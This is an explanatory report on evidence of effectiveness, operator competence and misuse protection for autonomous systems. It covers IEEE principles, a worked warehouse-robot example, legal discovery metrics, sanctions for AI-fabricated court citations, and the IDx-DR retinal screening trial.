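# Evidence of effectiveness, operator competence and protection against misuse as design requirements for autonomous systems

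## What the three requirements ask for

Autonomous and intelligent systems are machines and programs that carry out tasks with little or no step-by-step human control. Examples include driverless taxis, drones, software that reads medical images, and software agents that act on a computer for their user. Three requirements apply when someone decides whether to allow such a system: its maker should show that it works, its operators should have the skill to run it, and its design should protect against misuse.

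*Ethically Aligned Design* is a treatise from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that also publishes technical standards. Its first edition appeared in 2019. Volunteer committees wrote it, and a disclaimer at the front separates their views from the institute's official position. Its eight general principles include all three requirements, as effectiveness (the fourth), awareness of misuse (the seventh) and competence (the eighth). The others concern human rights, well-being, control over personal data, transparency and accountability. The treatise's law committee also counts effectiveness and competence among its four conditions of trust.

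### The principles and their recommendations

Principle 4 obliges creators and operators to provide evidence that a system is effective and fit for its purpose. The creator is the designer or manufacturer. The operator is the person or organisation that runs or supervises the system, as distinct from its maker and from those it affects. Effectiveness evidence means measurements showing that a system does its stated job, in its stated conditions, to a stated standard. The main recommendations are these:

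- Creators should define valid metrics for how well the system meets its objectives, keeps to standards and stays within risk tolerances. Users, safety certifiers and regulators should be able to get the results easily.
- Creators should explain how to read the metrics and how to respond to them.
- Where the measurements come from a sample, reports should allow for sampling error, for example with a confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with a result measured on a sample.
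- Creators should design the system so that others can pool the results of many deployments. For autonomous vehicles this means figures for a single car and for the whole fleet.

Pooling matters most for rare failures. A robot that makes 50 trips a day and fails once in 10,000 trips will fail about once in 200 days, and its owner may take it for a fluke. A fleet of 100 such robots will have a failure about every two days. The recommendations refer to "risk tolerances" but give no numbers for them, so someone else has to decide how good is good enough.

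Principle 8 requires creators to specify the knowledge and skill needed to operate a system safely, for its separate components and for the whole, and requires operators to meet that standard. The level can range from "intuitive" use guided by the design to fluency in statistics. IEEE also recommends safeguards against incompetent operation, such as warnings, fewer functions for novices than for advanced operators, and shutdown in risky conditions. Organisations that run a system should write down its purpose, who may operate it and after what training, how to measure its performance, and when an operator may have to override it. The creator must make overriding possible. Operators need not be experts in everything, but they should have access to people with the expertise they lack. The committee worries that as automated decisions become normal, operators will become less likely, and perhaps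 less able, to question them.

Principle 7 is the shortest and broadest of the three, and it contains no metric. Its headline requires creators to guard against "all potential misuses and risks" of a system in operation. The background text covers both deliberate and accidental misuse, with examples such as the hacking of driverless cars and the Microsoft chatbot Tay, which users manipulated into offensive talk. Only one of its two recommendations concerns design, stating that creators should know the methods of misuse and minimise the opportunity for them. The other concerns public education, which might include workshops on safe use held by police officers.

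### From a principle to something a person can check

A principle becomes a checkable requirement once six things are in writing: a claim, a measure, an acceptance threshold, a test, a checker and a consequence of failure. The claim must include the intended use, which is the task, users and conditions for which the maker says the system is fit. The acceptance threshold is the measured value that a system must reach to be approved or released. It must be fixed before the test, because a maker who has already seen the result can always find a threshold that the result meets.

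A hypothetical warehouse robot fetches bins of parts and carries them to packing stations. Before each trip, a screen shows the bin and the station, and a supervisor can stop the robot and correct the order.

| | Effectiveness | Operator competence | Protection against misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | On dry floors, with a trained supervisor on shift, the right bin reaches the right station | A supervisor who has finished the maker's two-day course stops wrong orders and lets right ones run | Staff cannot make the robot drive with a person on board or with its person sensor covered |
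| Measure | Share of trips that end correctly | Share of wrong orders stopped, and share of right orders stopped | Share of attempts in which the robot moves |
| Acceptance threshold | Lower end of the 95% confidence interval is at least 99% | At least 95% of wrong orders stopped, at most 5% of right ones | No movement in 300 attempts |
| Test | 2,000 trips in a working warehouse | 20 new supervisors, each with 40 planted errors among 400 orders | 300 attempts by warehouse staff who have instructions to get round the sensor |
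| Checker | A test laboratory independent of the maker | An assessor from outside both the maker and the warehouse | A safety inspector with power to stop the robot |
| Consequence of failure | The maker may not sell the robot for this use | The supervisor keeps to novice functions; if several fail, the maker revises the course | The robot stays out of service until the maker fixes the fault and repeats the test |

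Suppose that 1,990 of the 2,000 trips end correctly. The success rate is 99.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 99.1% to 99.8%, so the robot passes. If the maker had tried only 200 trips and seen one failure, the success rate would still have been 99.5%, but the interval would have extended down to about 97%, and the robot would have failed. Both trials would get the same result under a requirement that mentions only the success rate. This is the practical reason for the recommendation on sampling error.

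The competence column needs two measures because a supervisor who stops every order catches every error but brings the warehouse to a halt. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure people's use of AI advice, uses the same pair, over-reliance (accepting incorrect advice) and under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). An operator who avoids both has calibrated competence, meaning knowledge and skill matched to what the system can and cannot do. One weakness of the test is that a supervisor who stops 38 of 40 planted errors reaches the 95% threshold, even though their true rate could be anywhere between about 83% and 99%. The combined results of twenty supervisors, covering 800 errors, are much stronger evidence about the course than about any one supervisor.

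In the last column, the inspector can conclude from 300 attempts without a single movement, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of such attempts would succeed. This conclusion covers only attempts like the ones tested, and those of somebody who sets out to do harm would be different.

Researchers have already checked a property of this kind. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of a 2024 workshop, describes a simulated warehouse from a robotics competition organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. While an overhead robot worked, a monitoring program measured its distance from a human worker and compared it with limits from standards for robots that share space with people. But simulation can miss problems. The same report describes a robot arm for catching space debris, which had 20 written requirements. Some of them looked satisfactory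 in simulation, but tests on a physical rig then exposed gaps.

### Over-reliance and deliberate harm

The word "misuse" has two meanings in this field. Parasuraman and Riley gave it the narrower one in a 1997 paper that sorts people's dealings with automation into four categories. Use is when operators voluntarily switch automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which leads to poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever work remains.

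False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace them to designers who ignore how rare the danger is. If a person steps into the warehouse robot's path on one trip in 1,000, and the sensor detects 99% of these people but also triggers on 2% of clear trips, it will produce 99 true alarms and 1,998 false ones in 100,000 trips. Only about one alarm in 21 is real, and staff who learn this from experience will stop taking the alarm seriously, even though most people would consider the sensor accurate.

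Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, explain both errors by a mismatch between trust and capability. Trust that exceeds what the automation can do leads to misuse, and trust that falls short of it leads to disuse. Their example of misuse is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to step in after the automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers. They also distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour that also depends on workload and time. This is a good reason to test how supervisors respond to planted errors rather than use a questionnaire to measure their confidence in the robot.

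The same design fault can lead to both disuse and misuse. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI system that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers, who cannot always understand the recommendations in time. One controller starts to ignore them (disuse), while another accepts them without understanding them (misuse). The second controller may also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of language models that check software for security holes, draws on earlier human research to distinguish two resulting errors. People follow wrong advice (commission), or they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it (omission). The robot's supervisors could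 make either error. A test that plants wrong orders on the screen catches only errors of commission, so a fuller test would also include hazards that do not appear on the screen.

Designs should guard against under-reliance as well as over-reliance. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people who answer questions together with an AI system, cites a review in which under-reliance was the more common error, though context mattered a good deal. In the study's own experiment, people missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from the AI and let it mislead them on 1.7%.

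None of the four categories covers the person who wants to cause damage. IEEE uses "misuse" in the wider sense, which includes hackers and unscrupulous exploiters, and a designer who applies one text's definition to the other will protect against the wrong thing. Over-reliance and deliberate damage need different guardrails, which are features of the system, or of access to it, that prevent, limit or detect misuse. The useful guardrails against over-reliance support a well-meaning person's judgement, through clear displays of what the machine is doing, training on its typical errors, or a rule that the operator decides before seeing the machine's recommendation. According to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*, such a rule reduces over-reliance. Larwood and colleagues add monitoring of operators for unusual patterns of acceptance. A dismissed employee with a stolen password will click past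 a warning, so the warehouse also needs access control, a hard limit on speed near people that no account can lift, logs, and a way to cut off a compromised account quickly.

Operator competence and protection against misuse also need different tests. Testers can estimate the rate of careless errors from a sample. But an attacker searches for a method that works and then repeats it, so 300 failed attempts by warehouse staff are little evidence that a specialist would fail. A better test for misuse gives skilled outsiders a fixed amount of time and a fixed level of access, and the system fails if any of them succeeds.

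Some conduct falls between operator error and malicious misuse. For example, a worker might tape over the person sensor because false alarms keep stopping the robot and the shift has a quota to meet. The worker breaks the rule on purpose but means no harm. An interlock that halts the robot when something covers the sensor would help, but the cause lies with the designer who accepted the false alarms and the manager who set the quota, which is abuse in Parasuraman and Riley's sense. Over-reliance and malicious misuse can also overlap. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, has a separate risk category for over-reliance and unsafe use, and the category's description includes malicious actors who exploit users' trust in a system.

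### Evidence first, and the limits of "all potential misuses"

There is a case for demanding evidence of effectiveness first. Researchers, journalists and policymakers give much attention to whether an AI system is ethical or in line with human values, and can easily skip the prior question of whether it works or brings any benefit. A hospital can spend months on the fairness of a triage tool that sorts patients no better than chance. If the tool does not work, it has no benefit to weigh against its harms, and even the most skilled operator can only learn to ignore it. Complaining that a product does not do its job also gives people access to remedies they overlook in a debate about values.

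Some evidence exists only after release. A trial of 2,000 trips will almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in a million, and the recommendation on fleet data can be followed only once a fleet is operating. "Evidence first" is therefore most convincing as a rule about scale. A maker shows enough evidence to justify the next, somewhat larger deployment, and stops if the pooled results fall below the threshold.

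Principle 7 has a harder problem, because no one can guard against every potential misuse of a machine. The possibilities are endless, so a checker could never finish testing for them and the maker could never show compliance. Larwood and colleagues remark that it is challenging even to plan for all operational cases of a high-stakes system. Taken literally, the duty would also forbid most useful products, because a robot that can lift a heavy bin can also drop it on someone. IEEE in effect concedes the point by recommending only that creators minimise the opportunity for misuse.

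The usual reply is to limit the duty to foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside the intended use that the maker can predict from ordinary human behaviour or known motives. The EU AI Act has its own legal definition of the term. Riding on the robot is foreseeable because walking is tiring, and the taped sensor is foreseeable too. The limit makes the duty finite, but it also gives makers a reason not to look for misuses, since one that nobody thought about is easier to call unforeseeable. The requirement therefore has to cover the search for misuses as well as the result. The maker has to keep a written list of misuses, invite outsiders to extend it, and add every reported incident. Once a taped sensor has been reported, that misuse is foreseeable for every maker of warehouse robots.

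### How the requirements depend on one another

The warehouse robot's 99.5% success rate is the combined result of the robot and its supervisors. Suppose the robot got 200 of the 2,000 orders wrong and experienced supervisors corrected 190 of them, leaving ten errors. Novices who caught only 80% of the wrong orders would leave 40, and the success rate would fall to 98%, below the threshold, with the same robot. Effectiveness measured with experts is weak evidence of effectiveness with novices, so the claim has to specify the operators, and the test has to use people like them.

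Guardrails also change the effectiveness results. If the maker restricts novices to fixed routes, evidence from free routing no longer shows how the robot performs for them. If the robot slows down whenever a person is within three metres, it becomes safer but delivers fewer bins per hour, and a customer who bought it on the old figures has a fair complaint. Each new guardrail changes the system, so the maker needs to repeat the effectiveness test. The guardrail may also cause new false alarms and, as a result, more disuse.

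Engineers often bring evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* includes a study of drones that inspect underground mines, where there is no satellite positioning and a drone may lose its signal. The engineers listed the hazards, including fire and explosion, derived safety requirements from them, and gathered evidence in the laboratory and in simulation that the drone could retrace its path and land by itself.

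### How often anyone checks

Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues (2025), in *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development*, asked developers how they build and test such systems. The developers answered between April and June 2019, at about the time the IEEE principles came out, so their answers cannot show what effect the principles had. Of the 41 who answered the question on certification, 24% reported that their system had gone through a certification process. Of the autonomous components, 26% were part of a certified system.

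The 24% is based on 41 answers, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 14% to 39%. That interval assumes a random sample, but the survey was voluntary and 40% of respondents came from the space industry. The figure is still strikingly low given that about 45% of respondents rated the safety criticality of their application as catastrophic or hazardous, and another 39% as major. "Certification" could also mean little more than a check against the organisation's own rules, with no independent checker, since the standards that respondents named included internal ones.

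The same survey gives a rough picture of each requirement. Of 36 respondents, 83% had verified performance, 78% correctness and 56% safety. Only 11%, or four people, had verified security, the attribute most directly related to deliberate misuse. When an autonomous component broke its limits during operation, the most common responses were to notify a human operator (30%) and to hand over control to one (20%). Both depend on the operator's competence. Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues suggest that certification may have been rare because no standards suited to autonomous components were available in 2019. Some have appeared since, including a 2024 IEEE standard on fail-safe design. The team is now repeating the survey to see how practice has changed.

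## Legal document search and AI legal research

Parties to a lawsuit in the United States and several other countries must give each other the documents relevant to the dispute, in a process called discovery. Even an ordinary business case can involve millions of emails and files. Until about 2000, teams of junior lawyers read them all. Law firms then turned to cheaper contract lawyers, and later to technology-assisted review, in which software learns from documents that lawyers have labelled and predicts which of the rest are relevant. Judges needed evidence that this worked before they could accept it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran trials from 2006 to 2011 in the Legal Track of its Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), and IEEE's law committee later praised them as a model.

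### The four conditions of trust

The committee wanted to know how far society should let machines make decisions that affect people in the legal system. Its answer depends on "informed trust", which has four conditions: effectiveness, competence, accountability and transparency. Economou, who chaired the committee and runs H5, a company that searches documents for lawyers, lists these conditions in *Principles for the Trustworthy Adoption of AI in Legal Systems*. Accountability here means being able to divide responsibility among the people who designed, bought, ran and checked a system. Transparency means that people with a legitimate need can find out why the system behaved as it did.

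Effectiveness comes first because the other conditions cannot make up for a tool that does not work. If a search misses documents, knowing who was responsible or how the software ranks files does not recover them for the other side. IEEE's *Four Conditions for Building Trusted AI Systems* also says that a developer can claim to be transparent while offering only marketing or jargon, so the other conditions need sound evidence too. Economou wants meaningful, practical metrics that are actually used, along with sound methods, valid data and open results. He expects such evidence to prevent both uninformed adoption and uninformed refusal of AI.

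The committee considers each of the four conditions necessary and the four together sufficient. Their sufficiency is doubtful, because none of them deals directly with deliberate misuse. A party could remove its most damaging emails before the search begins, and then run an effective, well-documented search of what is left.

### Precision, recall and the discarded documents

Precision and recall measure how well a search worked. Precision is the share of selected documents that are relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant documents that the search selected. A report needs both, because a useless search can have perfect recall by selecting everything or perfect precision by selecting a single relevant email.

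Suppose software searches 1,000,000 documents and selects 100,000. Lawyers read all of these and find that 80,000 are relevant, which gives a precision of 80%. Recall is harder to measure because nobody has read the other 900,000. The lawyers draw a random sample of 2,000 from the discarded set and find 20 relevant documents, or 1%. If the same rate holds for the whole discarded set, the search missed about 9,000 relevant documents.

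| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 80,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Discarded (estimate) | 9,000 | 891,000 | 900,000 |

Recall is then 80,000 divided by 89,000, or about 90%. The 95% confidence interval for the 1% rate runs from about 0.6% to 1.5%, which corresponds to roughly 5,500 to 13,900 missed documents and a recall of 85% to 94%. As in the warehouse trial, a smaller sample would widen the interval. With 200 documents, two of them relevant, the interval for recall would run from about 71% to 99%.

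The 1% figure means little by itself. If the software had selected 10,000 documents, 8,000 of them relevant, and 1% of the remaining 990,000 were also relevant, it would have missed about 9,900 relevant documents and found fewer than half of the total.

An opponent can ask to see the 20 missed documents. If these are duplicates and trivial messages, the loss is small, but if most of them come from one executive's mailbox, the search handles that mailbox poorly and should be run again. A judge can compare the cost of further work with its likely yield. At a hypothetical price of $1 per document, reading the whole discarded set would cost $900,000, or about $100 for each relevant document found. The parties can also agree on an acceptance threshold before the search starts, for example that the lower end of the interval must be at least 80%.

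The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for disagreement about what "relevant" means. Two human reviewers seldom agree on more than about 70% of the documents that either calls relevant. If a second reviewer marked 30 of the 2,000 sampled documents as relevant instead of 20, the estimated recall would fall to 86%.

### What the TREC trials found

TREC gave every team the same collection of documents and the same mock requests. Assessors then judged samples of what each team had selected and rejected. Results varied widely. In *Be competent in AI before adopting, integrating it into your practice*, Tashea and Economou report that two processes did better than human reviewers, both from teams that combined lawyers with specialists in fields such as computer science, linguistics and statistics.

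The teams were generally poor at measuring their own accuracy. In 2011 one team estimated its recall on a task at 81%, but IEEE gives the actual figure as 56%. For the 89,000 relevant documents in the example above, the difference would be about 22,000 documents. A lawyer who believed the higher figure would have unknowingly misinformed the court. Tashea and Economou blame weak statistics and a failure to recognize that the job needed a statistician.

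Maura Grossman, a lawyer, and Gordon Cormack, a computer scientist, used data from the 2009 trials to compare technology-assisted review with manual review. Across five requests, the technology-assisted processes averaged about 77% recall and 85% precision, compared with 59% and 32% for the human reviewers. The results gave courts a realistic baseline for the software, which only had to do better than the people it would replace.

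The comparison is limited because Grossman and Cormack chose two teams that had done well, so the teams' results are not typical of the software on the market. Cormack had worked on one of these teams, and Economou's company was the other, although TREC scored both independently. The requests were mock ones, and no client's case depended on the manual reviewers. Like the warehouse robot's success rate, the figures also depend on who operates the software.

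Courts in the United States, Ireland, the United Kingdom and Australia have since approved technology-assisted review, the committee's model example. But by 2021 lawyers did not routinely evaluate their searches, and there was no consensus on what counts as a reasonable process or result. Grossman and Cormack themselves warned that some methods in use were not effective, and suggested that a recognised body should certify tools and protocols.

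### Research tools that write answers

In legal research, by contrast, a lawyer looks for statutes and past decisions that support an argument. Generative AI tools now answer legal research questions in prose, with citations, but they sometimes hallucinate, producing false statements or citing cases that do not exist. Many commercial legal tools try to prevent this with retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a database of real legal texts and then writes an answer based on the results.

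Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford University tested AI legal research tools in 2024 with just over 200 questions, some of which contained a false premise. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a source that did not support it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gives the rates as 17% to 33%. With about 200 questions per tool, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 12% to 23% for the best tool and 27% to 40% for the worst, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. At a 17% error rate, if errors were independent, the chance that ten answers were all sound would be about 16%. The questions were meant to be difficult, however, so the tools might do better on everyday ones.

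These rates are out of date because the makers have replaced the models behind their products. In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI compared three specialised legal products and ChatGPT with lawyers on 200 research questions, and all four scored higher overall than the lawyers. This is good evidence that such tools can be useful, but it does not update the 17% and 33% rates, because the comparison left out the main research products of LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, whose tools the Stanford team had tested.

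Both tests are weaker than a good discovery test in one respect. Lawyers in discovery have the whole collection and can sample what the software rejected, but nobody in legal research has a complete list of the authorities that a perfect answer would contain. A lawyer can look up a citation and find that it is invented, but nothing in the answer shows that a precedent is missing. Hallucination rates are closer to a measure of precision than of recall, so a tool that never hallucinates could still miss a precedent that decides the case.

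### Invented citations in court

The first well-known case was *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a New York federal court sanctioned lawyers in June 2023. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of court decisions, records ten fabricated cases there and ChatGPT as the tool. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that the database had 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. It had 1,398 in early May 2026 and, according to Sugar's *A Spoonful Of Sugar* (2026), 1,870 on 11 August. By 10 October the total was 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal technology vendor.

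The list grew steadily during 2026, by about five decisions a day in each of these intervals, roughly three times the average for 2025. Some additions are older decisions that were discovered late, and the database relies partly on tips from the public. With a few exceptions, it includes only decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. More importantly, nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI, so the count cannot be used to calculate an error rate.

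Of the 50 latest decisions that Charlotin listed in early May 2026, 28 concerned non-lawyers who represented themselves and 18 concerned lawyers. In three others, the disputed citations appeared in a judge's order or an arbitrator's award. A Quebec court annulled an arbitration award that relied on nonexistent authorities.

The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that Charlotin's data suggest specialised legal tools are more reliable than general chatbots. But this is weak evidence without figures for how often people use each tool, and the database's attributions to particular tools are sometimes uncertain. For example, it lists LexisNexis as the tool in *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, an April 2026 case, but the judge complained that the lawyer never explained where the citations came from, according to the order quoted in The Volokh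 Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026).

That order also shows how much an error count depends on the definition of an error. The judge counted a citation as fabricated only if the case could not be found by name, or if the citation did not lead to anything relevant. He left out real cases whose holdings the lawyer had completely mischaracterised, although the Stanford team would have classed an AI answer with that fault as a hallucination.

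### The duty of competence

The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes model rules of conduct, which bind lawyers only once a state adopts them. Model Rule 1.1 requires the knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation that a client's case reasonably needs. In 2012 the ABA amended Comment 8 to this rule to include keeping up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology. Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies the rule to generative AI. Under the opinion, lawyers must reasonably understand what the particular tool can and cannot do, though they need not become AI experts. How much they must check its output depends on the tool and the task.

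Economou pointed out in 2019 that people trust surgeons and pilots because both must meet professional standards before they start work, and that no such standards existed for operators of AI in legal systems. Lawyers still do not have to pass a test before using an AI research tool. Enforcement comes afterwards, usually when an opponent or a judge looks up a cited case and cannot find it. Federal courts rely mainly on Rule 11, under which a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in law.

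An Illinois case shows that a written policy may not prevent misuse of AI. Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes a firm of about 440 lawyers that required "meticulous" review of anything AI produced. Some of its lawyers, including the one who drafted the filing, had published warnings about unverified AI. The drafter still used ChatGPT and expected other partners to review her work. The lead lawyer did not consider checking the cases part of his final review. He told the court that only one of 58 citations was false, but the opposing lawyers found 14 places where the cited cases did not support the filing's claims. In December 2025 the court fined the firm $50,000 and the drafter $10,000.

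Other lawyers have used AI to check AI-generated work. In Louisiana, a clerk warned a lawyer about invented quotations in his draft. The lawyer told the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course. In the *Flycatcher* case in New York, a lawyer ran his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. Of the 60 cases in the brief, 14 did not exist, and he filed more false citations after the court had questioned him. The National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) recounts that the judge entered a default judgment against his client in February 2026, so the client lost without a trial. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 in fees and costs.

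These are examples of over-reliance by trained professionals, which the section on doctors examines through experiments. Unlike in many other examples, the correct check was easy and the operator knew about it, so better displays or more warnings would probably have helped little. The *Flycatcher* judge wrote that the lawyer would have broken Rule 11 even if his own account were true, because he submitted cases without reading them.

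Penalties have become more severe and now include referrals to the state bodies that can suspend a lawyer. *Atty Can't Duck Sanctions Over Alleged AI Fake Citations* (Muyskens, 2026) reports that a federal judge in Massachusetts removed a lawyer from a case, ordered him to pay fees, and in November 2026 refused to reconsider. It is hard to tell whether such penalties deter anyone. The number of decisions has not fallen, but AI use has probably grown, so the error rate per filing could have dropped. The professional duty does not apply to people who represent themselves, who make up more than half of the recent sample above.

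### Certificates and rules of evidence

Some courts require a certificate about the use of AI in filings. An order from the Eastern District of Texas, available on FindLaw, requires anyone who prepares a filing with AI to disclose this and name each tool. One US state goes further and requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately. Sugar counts 797 court orders on the use of AI in filings. Other courts see no need for such orders. Judges in the Alexandria division of the Eastern District of Virginia plan none and will rely on sanctions, according to Baker Botts (2026).

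Certificates may add little protection, because a lawyer who signs a brief without reading the cases can sign a certificate in the same way. In *Jimenez-Fogarty*, the lawyer swore that she typically checks citations by hand against legal databases, and the judge found this obviously false for the briefs in question. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that papers for the federal civil rules committee's October 2026 meeting advised against adding an AI certificate to Rule 11, on the ground that the existing rule is enough.

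Signing a certificate at least reminds honest people what to check, which may matter most for litigants without a lawyer. In England, the Civil Justice Council's final report leaves responsibility for legal drafting with lawyers and their regulators, but the council calls for urgent work on guidance for people who represent themselves. Lewis Silkin's *CJC Final Report On AI And Court Documents* (2026) explains that the council also wants witnesses to declare that AI did not generate or influence the substance of their statements.

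A stronger guardrail would be software that looks up every citation in a database at the moment of filing and returns the document if a case does not exist. Charlotin has developed a reference checker of this kind, which he promotes on his database's website. A lookup would catch invented cases, but a human would still need to check whether real cases had been misread.

The proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 covers AI output that a party offers as evidence, such as a program's conclusion that a doctor missed a diagnosis. Rule 702 already requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. A party might avoid these requirements by presenting the output without an expert, or through a technician who only ran the program. Rule 707 would apply the same requirements to the output itself.

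Public comment on the first draft of the rule ran from August 2025 to February 2026. Most commentators found the term "machine-generated" too broad, and some feared that the rule would affect routine evidence such as location data. The National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* also records the objection that poorer litigants could not afford the experts. The *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) presents a revised draft that refers to "artificial intelligence" and requires notice to the other side and, ordinarily, an expert. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, for which some commentators had suggested unbiased validation tests.

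The rule is not in force. The committee decided in May 2026 not to advance it, and in June the body above the committee sent the rule back for further study. At a hearing in Boston in October, experts struggled to distinguish AI output from ordinary software output. *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reports that by early November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project. Ontario has moved faster. *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (Legal 500, 2026) reports that the province's civil rules committee has sent the attorney general a proposal under which parties would disclose the AI system, its training methods and the prompts.

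### Whether non-binding standards can compel testing

Neither the duty of competence nor the draft of Rule 707 sets a minimum score for a tool. Linna (2021), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Legal Services*, asks whether "soft law", meaning standards without legal force, could fill this gap. He argues that it could define lawyers' existing, binding duties of competence to include evaluating whether an AI tool works. Companies could then enforce the standard indirectly by requiring it of the law firms they hire, and funders could do the same with legal aid programmes. Academics and charities could write checklists and publish who complies.

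Discovery is his main precedent, and it supports part of his argument. No statute required the TREC trials, but they produced measures that judges understood, and clients then pressed their lawyers to use the cheaper method. However, clients wanted to save money, and once courts had accepted the technology in general, there was less demand for evidence about each search. This explains why evaluation had not become routine by 2021.

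An American Bar Association working group that included Linna drafted guidelines under which lawyers and courts should require evaluations of the AI they use. Others in the association decided not to put the draft to a vote and asked the group to turn it into a white paper, which had not appeared by 2021.

Later events give him some support. Formal Opinion 512 is itself non-binding, and it gives lawyers a practical reason to test AI tools. A lawyer who has checked a tool's accuracy on a small set of contracts may not have to read every contract when the tool summarises a larger set. But in the sanctions cases above, judges punished lawyers for failing to read what they filed. None of these penalties depended on whether the lawyer had evaluated the tool, and a lawyer who reads every cited case can comply with Rule 11 while using a very poor tool.

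Soft law is most likely to work where a paying client or an opponent can demand a specific number. In discovery, they can ask for recall, its confidence interval and the sample size. A comparable standard for research tools would need secret questions with known answers, an agreed definition of hallucination, a list of leading authorities that a good answer must include, and a tester independent of the vendors. A large company could write such a test into its contracts with law firms without waiting for a court or legislature. IEEE has proposed its existing standard IEEE 1012 as a practical way to gather evidence of trustworthiness, but a client would still have to choose the threshold and refuse to pay for work done with tools that fail to meet it.

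## An eye-screening system that diagnoses without a doctor

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can demand evidence that a medical device works and keep the device off the market without it, whereas lawyers' clients have to ask for evidence that a research tool works. IDx-DR is software that detects diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina. In April 2018 it became the first AI system in any field of medicine that the FDA authorised to diagnose without a clinician interpreting the images. Its maker, IDx, is now called Digital Diagnostics, and the product is now called LumineticsCore.

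More than 24,000 people in the United States lose some of their sight to diabetic retinopathy each year, according to Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of patients with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should. IDx-DR moves the examination to the primary care clinic. A member of staff photographs each retina twice, and one algorithm checks whether the four photographs are good enough. Another detects typical signs of the disease, such as bleeding and fatty deposits, and combines them into a single result. According to the FDA's announcement, reprinted by Drug Discovery and Development, the system then reports either that the patient has more than mild retinopathy and needs a referral to an eye specialist, or that the result is negative and the patient should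 return in 12 months.

### The route to authorisation

Most AI devices reach the US market through "510(k)" clearance, which requires the maker to show that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This route does not require a prospective trial on people (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*). IDx-DR had no predecessor, so IDx used the "De Novo" route, which requires the maker of a new kind of device to show that the device is safe and effective in its own right.

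In a laboratory test, an almost identical version of the software had already detected 97% of cases in a stored set of photographs. IDx then planned a trial in clinics, with input from FDA on the design, the statistics and the thresholds. Before the first patient enrolled, an outside firm locked the software and barred IDx from access to it and to the results until the data were final. This safeguard was important because IDx paid for the trial and Abràmoff founded the company.

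The trial ran from January to July 2017. IDx applied to FDA on 12 January 2018 and received authorisation on 11 April. FDA had classed the product as a "breakthrough device", a status that brings closer and faster review, according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*. The authorisation created a new device class, retinal diagnostic software, with its own rules. Later products in the class can take the 510(k) route, as a rival product from AEYE Health did in November 2022.

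### What the trial measured

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test flags, the same calculation as recall in a document search. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears. Like recall and precision, the two are informative only together.

Ten primary care clinics enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy. Partway through, the clinics began to look for people with poorly controlled blood sugar so that the trial would include enough cases of retinopathy. This could have distorted the specificity, and the statistical plan included a correction for it.

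Abràmoff and colleagues judged the software against a reference standard that was much more thorough than the software's own examination. Certified photographers used a different camera to take stereoscopic pictures that covered more than twice as much of the retina. They also scanned the retina's thickness to detect the swelling called macular oedema. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote, without knowing the software's results.

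| | Value to rule out | Stated target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |
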